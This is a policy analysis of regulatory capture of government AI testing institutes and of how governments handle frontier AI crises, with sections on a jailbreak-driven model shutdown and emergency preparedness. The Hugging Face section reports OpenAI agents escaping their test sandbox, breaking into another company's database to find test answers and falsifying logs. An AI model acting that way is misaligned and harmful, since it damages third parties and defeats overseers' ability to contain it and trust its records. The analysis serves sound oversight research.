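Capture traditionally works through material reward. Officials go easy on a company because they want a job there or own its shares, or because its friends in the legislature control their budget. Cultural capture works through shared identity, status and social ties, and can affect officials who want nothing from the company. Cognitive capture works through dependence on the industry's information, concepts and methods. It can affect even officials who dislike the company, if they have no other source of data. Moritz von Knebel, in a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, writes that companies can exploit that dependence by overwhelming officials with complex material or by sharing only the evidence that suits them.

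James Kwak, a law professor, developed the cultural explanation to account for American bank regulation before the 2008 crisis. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak 2014) argues that many regulators sincerely believed that free financial markets were good for the public, and proposes three mechanisms to explain why that belief spread so easily among them.

People are quicker to trust members of their own group. In experiments, participants gave those members more money even when the researchers had formed the groups arbitrarily. Kwak describes a bank executive who mistook a visitor for an employee of the new consumer protection bureau and introduced himself. "No, I'm one of you," replied the visitor, who worked for the bank's regular regulator. A government AI tester who trained at OpenAI may see OpenAI's safety staff as fellow researchers and a sceptical Treasury official as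 an outsider. The tester might then accept the company's word that it had fixed a flaw.

Status also affects whom people believe. In one experiment, researchers labelled some participants "stars", supposedly for their trivia quiz scores but actually almost at random. The stars received better offers in a bargaining game. Bankers had wealth, glamour and the support of famous economists, which most influenced the regulators who couldn't follow the mathematics. AI companies have similar advantages. For example, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has a Nobel Prize. An official who can't assess a safety argument may be tempted to judge it by the status of the person making it.

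Officials find it harder to act against people they meet regularly. UK AISI and OpenAI talked roughly weekly for several months in 2025, so a tester who wrote a damning report would have had to face the same engineers the next week. Friendships with campaigners could in principle influence officials just as strongly in the other direction, but industry usually has the staff to keep attending meetings. Early in 2011 the head of the American derivatives regulator estimated that large institutions and corporations accounted for over 90% of the 475 meetings his agency had held in five months.

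These mechanisms are plausible, but it is nearly impossible to prove that they influenced a particular decision, because officials always have other reasons for what they believe. Kwak (2016) concedes this in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*. The experiments mostly involve small sums and strangers, so they don't show how much a professional tester's judgment would shift.

### How an honest agency can favour industry

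Cognitive capture can occur even when officials are unbiased. Nolan McCarty, a political scientist at Princeton, wrote about it after the financial crisis in *Complexity, capacity, and capture* (2013) and developed the argument with a formal model in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017).

In the later model, a legislature decides whether to give an agency power over a firm. The firm knows what different policies would do, but the agency doesn't. The agency can learn only by monitoring the firm's efforts to regulate itself, and it then has to act on what it learns. The more complex the field, the closer the outcome is to what the firm wants. If the agency's aims differ from the firm's, the firm also invests less in regulating itself, because it fears the agency will use the results against it. An AI company in that position might run fewer safety tests, since each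 one could give officials a reason to restrict its model.

A simplified example, which is not McCarty's own, shows how this works. Suppose the right strictness for a rule could be anywhere from 0 to 100 with equal probability. The company knows the right figure but recommends one that is 10 points too lenient. An honest agency that knows nothing can set the rule at 50, which will be wrong by 25 points on average, or follow the company and be wrong by 10. It should follow the company. If it has a probability *c* of discovering the right figure for itself, the average bias is 10 × (1 − *c*):

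| Agency's chance of finding the answer itself | Average bias toward the company |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 points |
| 20% | 8 points |
| 70% | 3 points |
| 90% | 1 point |

The officials are equally honest in every row. An agency that knew exactly how slanted the advice was could add the 10 points back, but it would rarely know that without its own expertise.

In their *Conclusion* to the volume that contains McCarty's and Kwak's chapters, Moss and Carpenter note McCarty's point that relying on industry may still be better for the public than banning an activity or leaving it unregulated. A rule that leans toward industry may therefore be the best an ignorant agency can do, so it isn't enough to show capture. Kwak argues that ignorance also makes cultural capture more likely, because people who can't compare two arguments side with whomever they trust.

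### What the aviation regulator didn't know about the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had legal power, decades of experience and its own engineers, but still lost track of a dangerous change to the Boeing 737 MAX. It had long let Boeing employees approve parts of Boeing's designs on its behalf. By the time of the MAX, around 1,500 people worked in the Boeing unit that handled these approvals, and the FAA had a few dozen staff to oversee it.

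The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing's early design let it move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, but Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Key FAA officials didn't learn of the change or grasp what it meant. The software could act on a faulty reading from a single sensor. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died.

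An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. As in McCarty's model, the regulator saw the system largely through the company's own compliance work. But hiring more experts would not have helped where managers ignored them. The House transportation committee reported in 2020 that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, and that Boeing had withheld crucial information.

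Safety had also improved steadily for decades under delegation, so delegation does not always lead to disaster. The FAA had too few people close to the design to notice when an approval no longer matched the product. AI testers could easily make the same mistake, because a company can change a model or its safeguards after the last government test. UK AISI, for example, never managed to check the final version of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards.

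### Does hiring from industry make it better or worse?

The example above suggests that a government should hire whoever knows the most. Those people mostly work in industry, and Kwak's account suggests they will bring its outlook with them.

*Going Into Government* (Hübert, Rezaee and Colner, 2021) uses a formal model to defend hiring industry insiders. In the model, an interest group offers to improve the quality of a policy in return for moving it toward the group's preferences. Officials gain from quality, *q*, and lose the square of the policy's distance, *d*, from the one they wanted. If both matter equally, their net gain is *q* − *d*². Suppose an AI company offers a well-built testing regime with a quality of 9. Officials who can build nothing themselves will accept it even if it is 3 units from what they wanted, because 9 − 3² = 0. Officials who could build a regime worth 5 to them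 won't go further than 2 units, because 9 − 2² = 5. Hiring an insider improves what the government can build itself, so the company can't move the policy as far toward its own preferences, even if the insider still agrees with the company.

Hübert and colleagues state openly that their result assumes the insider can't change what the government wants. Kwak fears that the insider can. The strictness example can combine the two views. Suppose an agency with a 20% chance of finding the right answer, and an average bias of 8 points, hires someone from the company who raises the chance to 70% but shades the findings by 4 points in the company's favour. The average bias falls to 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.8. The hire helps unless the shading exceeds about 7 of the company's 10 points. The less an agency knows, the more bias it can tolerate in an expert, so an office that already has 100 specialists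 should be much choosier.

Evidence on real officials is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and that much of this leniency extended to other prospective employers. The patents also appeared to be of lower quality, judging by how often later patents cited them. The leniency was strongest when the firms were hiring, which fits the hope of material reward better than general sympathy for inventors.

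Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Overall, the pattern suggested that lawyers enforced the law aggressively to show future employers how good they were, although there were some signs of lawyers going easy on companies to win favour.

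The two studies may disagree because the employers wanted different things. A firm that applies for patents gains directly from a lenient examiner. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC wants lawyers who can win, and SEC lawyers can show that they can by winning cases for the agency. An AI tester could face either incentive. Breaking a company's safeguards demonstrates skills that its security team needs, so the prospect of a job there should encourage hard testing. But advising a minister to delay the company's most important release would cost the company far more money, so the same prospect could discourage that advice.

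Neither study measures outlook directly. In a 2014 working paper for the Dutch central bank, Dennis Veltrop and Jakob de Haan surveyed financial supervisors and found that those who identified more with the financial sector performed worse. Supervisors who had spent longer in the sector tended to identify with it more. Of the three studies, this one comes closest to testing cultural capture, but it shows an association within one profession, and a poor supervisor might have come to identify with banks for other reasons.

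AI may be a harder case than any of these. A patent examiner has thousands of possible employers, while a frontier evaluator who wants to keep doing the same work outside government has perhaps five large companies and a few non-profits to choose from. Offending one company therefore rules out a larger share of the evaluator's options. But AI testers can often rerun a test, and an attack that defeats a safeguard works whatever the tester thinks of the company. Sympathy for a company could more easily affect which tests they choose and how they word their conclusions.

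### How AI companies influence their testers

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) is the most systematic account of industry influence on American AI policy, though it is now mainly of historical interest. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about the channels that companies used. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy, ten influence over academics, nine the management of information and seven cultural capture through status. The experts mainly feared that companies would secure weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals over others.

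These are counts of what experts perceived, so they don't show that any channel changed a policy. The interviews also took place before the American institute changed its name and mandate, and before the EU had enforcement powers. Later work has focused more on particular proposals than on how common each channel is.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has several links to industry. Its chief technology officer once led OpenAI's governance team, its chair is a technology investor, and its website says that working closely with companies helps it support their safety decisions. Adair Turner, who chaired Britain's financial regulator after the 2008 crisis, used the phrase "cognitive capture" for supervisors who slipped into solving problems with a bank instead of enforcing rules against it. UK AISI has no rules to enforce, so much of its job is solving problems with companies. The danger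 is that its staff begin to measure success by how many flaws a company fixes and stop asking whether the company should release the model.

Voluntary access gives companies influence even if they make no threats. Testers know that a company could give its next model to somebody else, so they may soften a report before the company sees it. The British government's memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic add to this influence because they also cover matters such as AI in public services. A minister who wants help with those has a reason to keep the company happy, whatever the testers think. OpenAI has also contributed money to the Alignment Project, a fund for public research that the institute runs. None of this is improper, and the fund probably benefits from the money, but the contribution gives the institute another reason to avoid a quarrel with OpenAI.

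### OpenAI's plan for a stronger center

In June 2026, OpenAI asked Congress to strengthen the American center that tests its models. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes making the center permanent and giving it more money, faster hiring, secure computing and a director who reports to a cabinet member. AI researchers could serve temporary "tours of duty" there. Once the center was ready, developers would have to submit the most capable models to it for evaluation before release.

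Much of this would reduce dependence on industry, since a center with its own computers and better-paid staff can find out more for itself. But the center could not block a release. If it missed a statutory deadline for lack of staff or hardware, the company could release the model without penalty. In the earlier staffing example, one model takes 80 person-weeks to test, so a center with 22 testers could finish only one in four weeks. If three companies submitted models together with a four-week deadline, two could release theirs without a completed evaluation.

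Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed the plan line by line in a commentary also called *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Khan (2026) objects that the center would develop key measurements with the firms it was measuring, including ways to track recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. She accepts that the government lacks the model access, methods and talent to do this alone today, but argues that it could acquire them. Because there are roughly five frontier companies, she thinks government assessors could be faster and more independent than the new industry of private assessors that OpenAI wants the center to certify.

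Khan also warns that state rules could end before the center is ready. OpenAI wants federal law to override state laws on the same frontier risks. Congress could do that in one vote, but the center would need years to build its methods. If the override came first, companies would for a time face neither the state rules nor a working federal system. OpenAI wants the override only with a comprehensive federal framework in place, including a formal role for the center. But it also wants the center to gain new duties gradually, as its staff and funding allow, and it doesn't say whether the center's tests must be working when the state rules lapse.

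By Carpenter and Moss's test, the plan is evidence that a company tried to influence its regulator, which any company may do openly, but it isn't yet evidence of capture. For that, Congress would first have to adopt the parts that favour OpenAI, and a critic would have to explain why the public needed something else. Companies also want different things. Eight days later, Anthropic published a rival framework that would let the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests. According to Khan, Anthropic modelled this on the FAA, which had that power over the 737 MAX.

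### What would show that a company had captured its testers?

Documents would be the best evidence. A draft might call a safeguard inadequate and the published version might call it promising, when all that happened in between was a complaint from the company. A whistleblower might describe managers who dropped a test because a developer disliked it. A company might cut off access after a harsh report and restore it once the reports became milder. Each would show both the company's action and the change in the findings, as Carpenter and Moss ask.

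No such case has come to light at any of the three offices. UK AISI has also published work that companies would not have welcomed, such as its simulation of GPT-6 Astra's supply-chain attacks, and it warned Burnham that current safety techniques might not be adequate. This is moderately good evidence that companies don't control what the institute says. It is weaker evidence about what the institute leaves out, because outsiders rarely see drafts or company comments, or learn which tests were never run.

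Too few AI evaluations have been done for statistics to settle the question soon. Suppose testers with no ties to a company report a serious flaw in 40% of evaluations, and testers with ties do so in 30%. A researcher would need about 350 evaluations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of significance. The American center had completed just over 40 in total by May 2026. Researchers can find a modest bias among patent examiners because examiners make so many decisions, but they would miss the same bias among AI testers.

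It would also be a mistake to assume without evidence that an industry has captured its regulator. Moss and Carpenter describe a supposedly classic case, in which American broadcasters were said to have persuaded their regulator in 1927 not to open more of the radio spectrum to competitors. Researchers who returned to the records found essentially no evidence of this. Every major interest group, including listeners and manufacturers, had supported the decision.

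### Could AI-safety organisations capture the testers instead?

Interests other than industry can also sway an agency. Critics sometimes accuse the US Environmental Protection Agency of leaning toward environmental groups, and Kwak suggests that people who choose to work there probably arrive with strong views about protecting the environment. Many researchers who take a pay cut to test AI models for catastrophic risk presumably also arrive with strong views about that risk.

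Funding and careers connect these experts to a fairly small community. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, where Muehlhauser led AI grantmaking, was funding a fellowship that paid for AI specialists to work in Congress and federal agencies. In April 2024 the American institute appointed Paul Christiano as its head of AI safety. He had worked at OpenAI and then founded a non-profit for alignment research, and he was known for taking the risk of an AI takeover seriously. He was also among the best-qualified people for the job. These links show a shared outlook, but they don't show that a funder dictated any finding.

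The likely errors would be false alarms and a narrow choice of subjects. In the minister's example, if the test wrongly flagged 30% of harmless models instead of 10%, the expected loss would rise from 4.9 to 6.7. The test would become worthless only if it wrongly flagged more than about 56%. This threshold is high because the example treats a dangerous release as 20 times as bad as a needless restriction. Someone who thinks the ratio is lower will worry more about alarmist testers.

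Industry and safety funders can share people and priorities, so their influences do not reliably offset each other. Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board while he worked for a safety funder. Khan points out that OpenAI's plan confines "safety" to catastrophes, such as biological attacks and loss of control, and leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs. Safety funders may prefer that focus because they think catastrophes matter most. Khan observes that it is also convenient for companies, since everyday harms create most of the continuing compliance costs. A testing institute could satisfy both groups and still neglect harms that the public cares about.

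### Which remedies fit which route?

| Remedy | Route it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling-off periods | Material reward | Deter recruits; leave outlook unchanged |
| Divestment | Material reward | Costly for people with unvested shares |
| Legal right of access | Dependence on the company's goodwill | Useless without staff who know what to ask for |
| Publication | All three, by letting outsiders check | Doesn't work for secret tests |
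| Rival teams | Shared outlook and shared methods | Two teams from one background make the same mistakes |
| Outside review | Shared outlook | Reviewers may depend on industry too |

A cooling-off period bars former officials from working for a company they oversaw, usually for a year or two. It directly addresses the patent examiners' incentive, but it might also weaken the incentive that seems to have made the SEC's lawyers work harder. With so few employers in the market, a broad ban could deter the best candidates. Hübert and colleagues warn that rules against hiring from industry can increase the industry's influence by leaving the government less able to do its own work. A narrower rule would let former OpenAI staff join an institute but keep them off evaluations of OpenAI's models for two years. A team of 100 could manage this, but it would be much harder for a team of 12.

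Divestment is easier to defend, because owning shares in Anthropic doesn't help a tester do the job. When giving up unvested shares would be too expensive, recusal is the next best option. Neither measure addresses bias in testers who have sold all their shares but still admire their former colleagues.

A legal right of access removes the fear that a company will withhold its next model. The EU has had one since August 2026, while Britain and the US would need legislation. The FAA's experience suggests also requiring developers to report important changes made after a test, since officials can't ask about changes they don't know of. Governments should still leave companies some reason to volunteer information. Tai's *Regulatory Capture and Quality* presents a formal model in which industry produces more information when it has a chance to sway the regulator, so completely isolating officials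 from industry could leave them worse informed.

Publication would be the most cost-effective safeguard. An institute could publish its findings alongside the company's comments and list every change it made in response. If some material were too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, a legislative committee with security clearance could hold the full version. OpenAI's plan would let companies redact their own safety reports. Khan similarly proposes giving a regulator the complete text so that it can check what they removed.

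Rival teams help only if they think differently. Kwak suggests appointing independent devil's advocates inside agencies. In AI, one team could argue that a model is safe, and another, with no former employees of the developer, could try to refute that argument. Creating several competing agencies is less promising. Moss and Carpenter observe that if the underlying problem is a shortage of expertise, as in McCarty's model, dividing responsibility may make each agency more dependent on industry. A country with 40 specialists would do better to keep them together and compare results with an ally.

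For outside review, Kwak recommends academic advisory boards. In AI, many of the academics who would be obvious choices receive funding or computing from companies or work for them part-time, and ten of the 17 experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues named influence over academics as a channel for industry. A body that oversees many industries may be harder to sway, since no single industry matters much to it. Moss and Carpenter report this argument about the White House office that reviews regulations from across the American government. Britain's National Audit Office and the US Government Accountability Office are in a similar position. Their auditors could compare drafts with published reports, check who had worked for whom and ask why a test was dropped, and they would need only a few borrowed specialists to understand the answers.

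## Could governments respond to a sudden frontier AI crisis?

In a sudden crisis, ministers may have only hours to consult the government's experts. In June 2026 the US government forced a frontier model offline about a day after Amazon's chief executive warned a cabinet member about a flaw in the model's safeguards. Officials acted quickly but did much worse at assessing how serious the flaw was. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company a month later, private firms did almost all the visible work of discovering and explaining the attack.

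### From warning to lesson in five steps

To respond well, a government has to detect an event, judge its severity, find the authority to act, coordinate agencies and companies, and learn from what happened. Technical staff are needed at each step, but they also depend on things they cannot supply themselves.

| Step | What technical staff do | What they need from others |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Read incident reports and look for signs of misuse or escape | Companies that report promptly |
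| Judge severity | Reproduce the problem and compare it with what other models can do | Access to the model at short notice |
| Find authority | Tell lawyers what an order would do to the system in practice | A suitable legal power |
| Coordinate | Give every agency and company the same technical account | A minister who is clearly in charge |
| Learn | Preserve records, reconstruct events and repeat the tests | Permission to publish, and managers who act on the findings |

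The weakest step in a response often limits how well the whole response works. Suppose a response has five steps, four of which each succeed 90% of the time and one only 20%. If the steps are independent, the whole response works about 13% of the time. Making the four strong steps perfect would raise that only to 20%, while bringing the weak one up to 90% would raise it to 59%. A government will therefore gain very little from hiring more testers if its main problem is that nobody reports incidents.

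### How the US took Fable offline

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity, and Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports, citing a source close to the company, that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that the government had not objected.

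Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. The government heard about it almost by accident. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem on 11 June during a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the threat to the financial system. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

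| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the jailbreak |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic takes both models offline |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts some trusted partners for Mythos 5; OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
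| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

Anthropic and the government disagree about how much warning the company had on 12 June. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without describing the threat. An official said the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable 5. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It barred every foreign national from the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in time, so it shut the models off for everyone.

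### How serious was the jailbreak?

Officials needed to know whether the jailbreak gave users anything dangerous that they couldn't already get elsewhere. A small technical team could have begun to answer this by giving the same task to several older models. Anthropic did so and found that less capable models could identify the same software vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code that exploited one of the vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

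Anthropic had a stake in this result, but outside specialists reached similar conclusions. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. Dozens of security practitioners considered the controls misguided, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

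The administration consulted experts before it acted. A White House official quoted in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) said officials had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had "proof". The NSA has the skills to judge a jailbreak, but it wasn't a neutral reviewer. The Washington Post reported that the agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

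The earlier dispute was about who could use Mythos. Herrera and Nolan report that the administration approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations, and that the company then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. According to a source close to the company, Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecommunications company's access when the government asked. By June, officials were deciding partly whether they could trust Anthropic, which they could not have settled by testing Fable 5.

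A quick test would still have been valuable, even if officials were right to take the model offline first. Suppose a jailbreak has a 30% chance of being serious. Each day online does 4 units of harm if it is serious, and each day offline does 1 unit if it isn't. A reliable test takes a day. The expected harm during the test is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 units if the model stays online and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 units if it goes offline, so officials should take it offline while they test it. But if nobody tests it and it stays offline for 18 days, as long as the controls lasted, the expected harm is 0.7 × 18 = 12.6 units. In this example, most of the benefit of having experts available comes from ending a mistaken shutdown early.

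In the real case, talks had reached an impasse by 16 June. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, although many specialists think no developer can build them. Anthropic eventually trained a filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but the filter also refuses harmless coding requests more often.

Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates how much a jailbreak lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on the first criterion. A shared scale would help officials and companies discuss severity in the same terms, but governments would need staff who could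 score jailbreaks themselves, because companies that sell models have a reason to give low scores.

### An export law used as an off switch

The Commerce Department had no law designed for recalling an AI model, so it used two powers from export law. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, finds no precedent for using these powers to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

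The department also treated use of a model over the internet as an export, although it had told companies in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

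The choice of law also determined who lost access. An export control covers only foreigners, although a jailbreak is just as useful to an American criminal. In practice, this one amounted to a worldwide ban. A power to order a repair, or to suspend one risky capability for a few days, would have suited the problem better. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process.

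### What part did the US center's tests play?

Transformer calls the US center, then named CAISI, peripheral to the decision on Mythos and Fable. It reports that the center seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown and that its head, Chris Fall, received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer also repeats Politico's list of the officials who discussed the first response, and that list includes three White House aides and no one from the center. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, when the models were already offline.

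The center did more to help end the restrictions. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards before the controls ended. But in his announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited his department's export bureau, which had evaluated the risk that the models would reach the wrong users (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). He also relied on Anthropic's promises to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls. The center's findings may well have reassured him, but it isn't clear how much they mattered.

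Accounts of GPT-5.6's release differ more. The White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to delay the full launch, according to The Tech Portal's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout delayed amid US national security review* (2026), and about 20 customers got early access. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sent customers' names to the government, which gave feedback. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman supported safety testing but said he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*).

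In Transformer's view, the center was peripheral here too. But Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the center tested GPT-5.6 before its wide release, while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. According to Quartz (2026), Altman described a back and forth in which federal reviewers raised concerns for the company to resolve. These accounts can all be true if the center ran the tests and more senior officials decided what to do with the results. GPT-5.6 is therefore the better example of American decision-makers using expert findings, but it is still a fairly weak one because neither the government nor OpenAI has said which concerns the reviewers raised or what OpenAI changed.

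The tests had no official role in deciding whether a model could be released. A White House official told Axios that the government neither requires nor grants permission for a release. But in June another official had said that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration first. A company that has just seen a competitor lose its best model overnight will probably act on the June statement.

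No single official was clearly in charge. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had been too slow. Cairncross and Fall were both holding technical meetings in Washington, and Cairncross's head of policy was about to leave. The vetting framework President Trump had ordered on 2 June did not yet exist.

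Lack of authority limited the government most in the Fable case. It already had information from Amazon and Anthropic, and experts at the NSA and the center. But it had no legal power suited to the problem, and no rule required anyone to hear the center's findings before acting. With GPT-5.6, testers got about two weeks through a request that OpenAI could have refused.

### Who discovered the attack on Hugging Face?

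The attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, began inside an OpenAI test. OpenAI had reduced its models' usual refusals and was measuring how well they could turn software flaws into working attacks. ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'* explains that the test environment's only outside connection was a system for installing software packages. The models found an unknown flaw in that system and used it to get onto the internet. They then guessed that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test and broke into its production database to find them.

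Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and it told the public the next day. The behaviour that led to the intrusion had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the attack (CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*), and OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings that its models were breaking out of their test environments (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)).

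Private organisations also led the investigation. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* says that OpenAI worked with the security company CrowdStrike and that METR and Redwood Research assessed the incident separately. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company hired outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. Law enforcement may have done useful work in private, but no government agency appears to have detected the attack or identified its source.

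OpenAI's own safety committee oversaw the company's review. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wanted OpenAI to release the agents' complete records so independent researchers could work out what happened (Shah (2026), in *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*). A government with the power to demand those records could have given them to its own specialists without publishing anything dangerous.

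The main constraint here was a lack of information. Even UK AISI's specialists couldn't have recognised a problem in an internal OpenAI system that nobody had told them about. If OpenAI had reported the behaviour in May, government specialists could have warned likely targets and asked how the company had isolated its tests.

Once the information arrived, a lack of expertise could easily have become the main problem. METR's August review found that OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At two minutes each, one investigator would need about 58 forty-hour weeks to read them all. Investigators would have to use AI to sort the records and then check its work, especially because the agents had falsified some logs.

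Former officials and security experts interviewed for *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (DiMolfetta, 2026) warned that old systems, contractors and agencies' own use of AI could give AI agents similar routes into federal networks.

### An incident reported after 84 days

Australia had already had an incident on a government system. A portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, was accessed on 18 June 2026, but the government did not receive a report until 10 September, 84 days later. Investigators may have lost evidence by then. For example, a system that keeps access records for 60 days would have deleted those from 18 June by September.

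Lack of information was again the main constraint. More model testers would have made little difference, because they had nothing to test until somebody reported the incident. Ordinary security staff might have found the incident sooner, since the portal was a public system and the government didn't need a company's permission to monitor it. A country with no frontier AI companies may get more protection from monitoring its own networks than from opening a testing institute.

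Laws that require companies to report incidents are still new, and their deadlines vary.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 to 15 days, depending on the type of harm |

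All these deadlines are much shorter than 84 days, but they wouldn't necessarily have helped Australia. They require reports to authorities in California, New York or Brussels, which may not share them with the Australian government. The deadlines generally run from when a company learns of an incident, so a company that monitors its agents badly can report long after the incident without missing a deadline. California's definition of a critical safety incident also focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it might not cover an agent that enters a government portal and harms nobody.

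Winter and Bullock distinguish these reporting duties, under which companies send information to an agency, from transparency rules, which make companies publish it. They favour federal reporting because states generally lack the secure systems and staff to handle sensitive details. The Biden administration proposed a rule that would have made frontier developers report test results and security measures. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The government abandoned the proposal after Trump revoked Biden's AI order. Companies would still have needed to send an urgent warning about an attack, but regular reporting would have given them a secure channel and officials who knew what to do with the warning.

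*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus formed in the House of Representatives in November, with more than two dozen members. When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, the caucus plans to use its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community to assess the causes and advise Congress.

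The caucus could help coordinate the response, because its members can quickly call several agencies and explain the incident to colleagues. But it is a poor substitute for technical staff. It can't force a company to answer questions, and some of its contacts may work for the company that caused the incident. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand incident reporting. If Congress passed it, the caucus would have better evidence.

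### What studies and exercises have found

Most research on AI emergencies has been desk research. In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Akash Wasil and colleagues examined whether the US government could detect, prevent and respond to three hypothetical threats: a powerful system escaping human control, a foreign actor stealing a model's files, and users getting around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. The study identified gaps and recommended ways to fill them, but it predates the 2026 incidents and the current administration. Its method can identify missing plans or powers, but it can't show whether officials would follow a plan under pressure.

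In 2025 the research organisation RAND published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, which covers detection, escalation and containment. Escalation means passing a warning to someone who can act on it, which OpenAI failed to do in the weeks before July. A government would struggle to contain a system if the developer had ignored its own warnings.

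RAND has also run a crisis game called Robot Insurgency. Players acted as senior US national security officials during cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, before they knew whether a state, criminals or AI agents acting alone were responsible. Their choices depended heavily on who was behind the attacks. The players worked from fictional evidence and faced no real political rivals, so the game is a weak guide to what a president would do. But the Hugging Face attack confirms that attribution can take time even when the developer cooperates, since OpenAI took four days after the public disclosure to identify its own agents.

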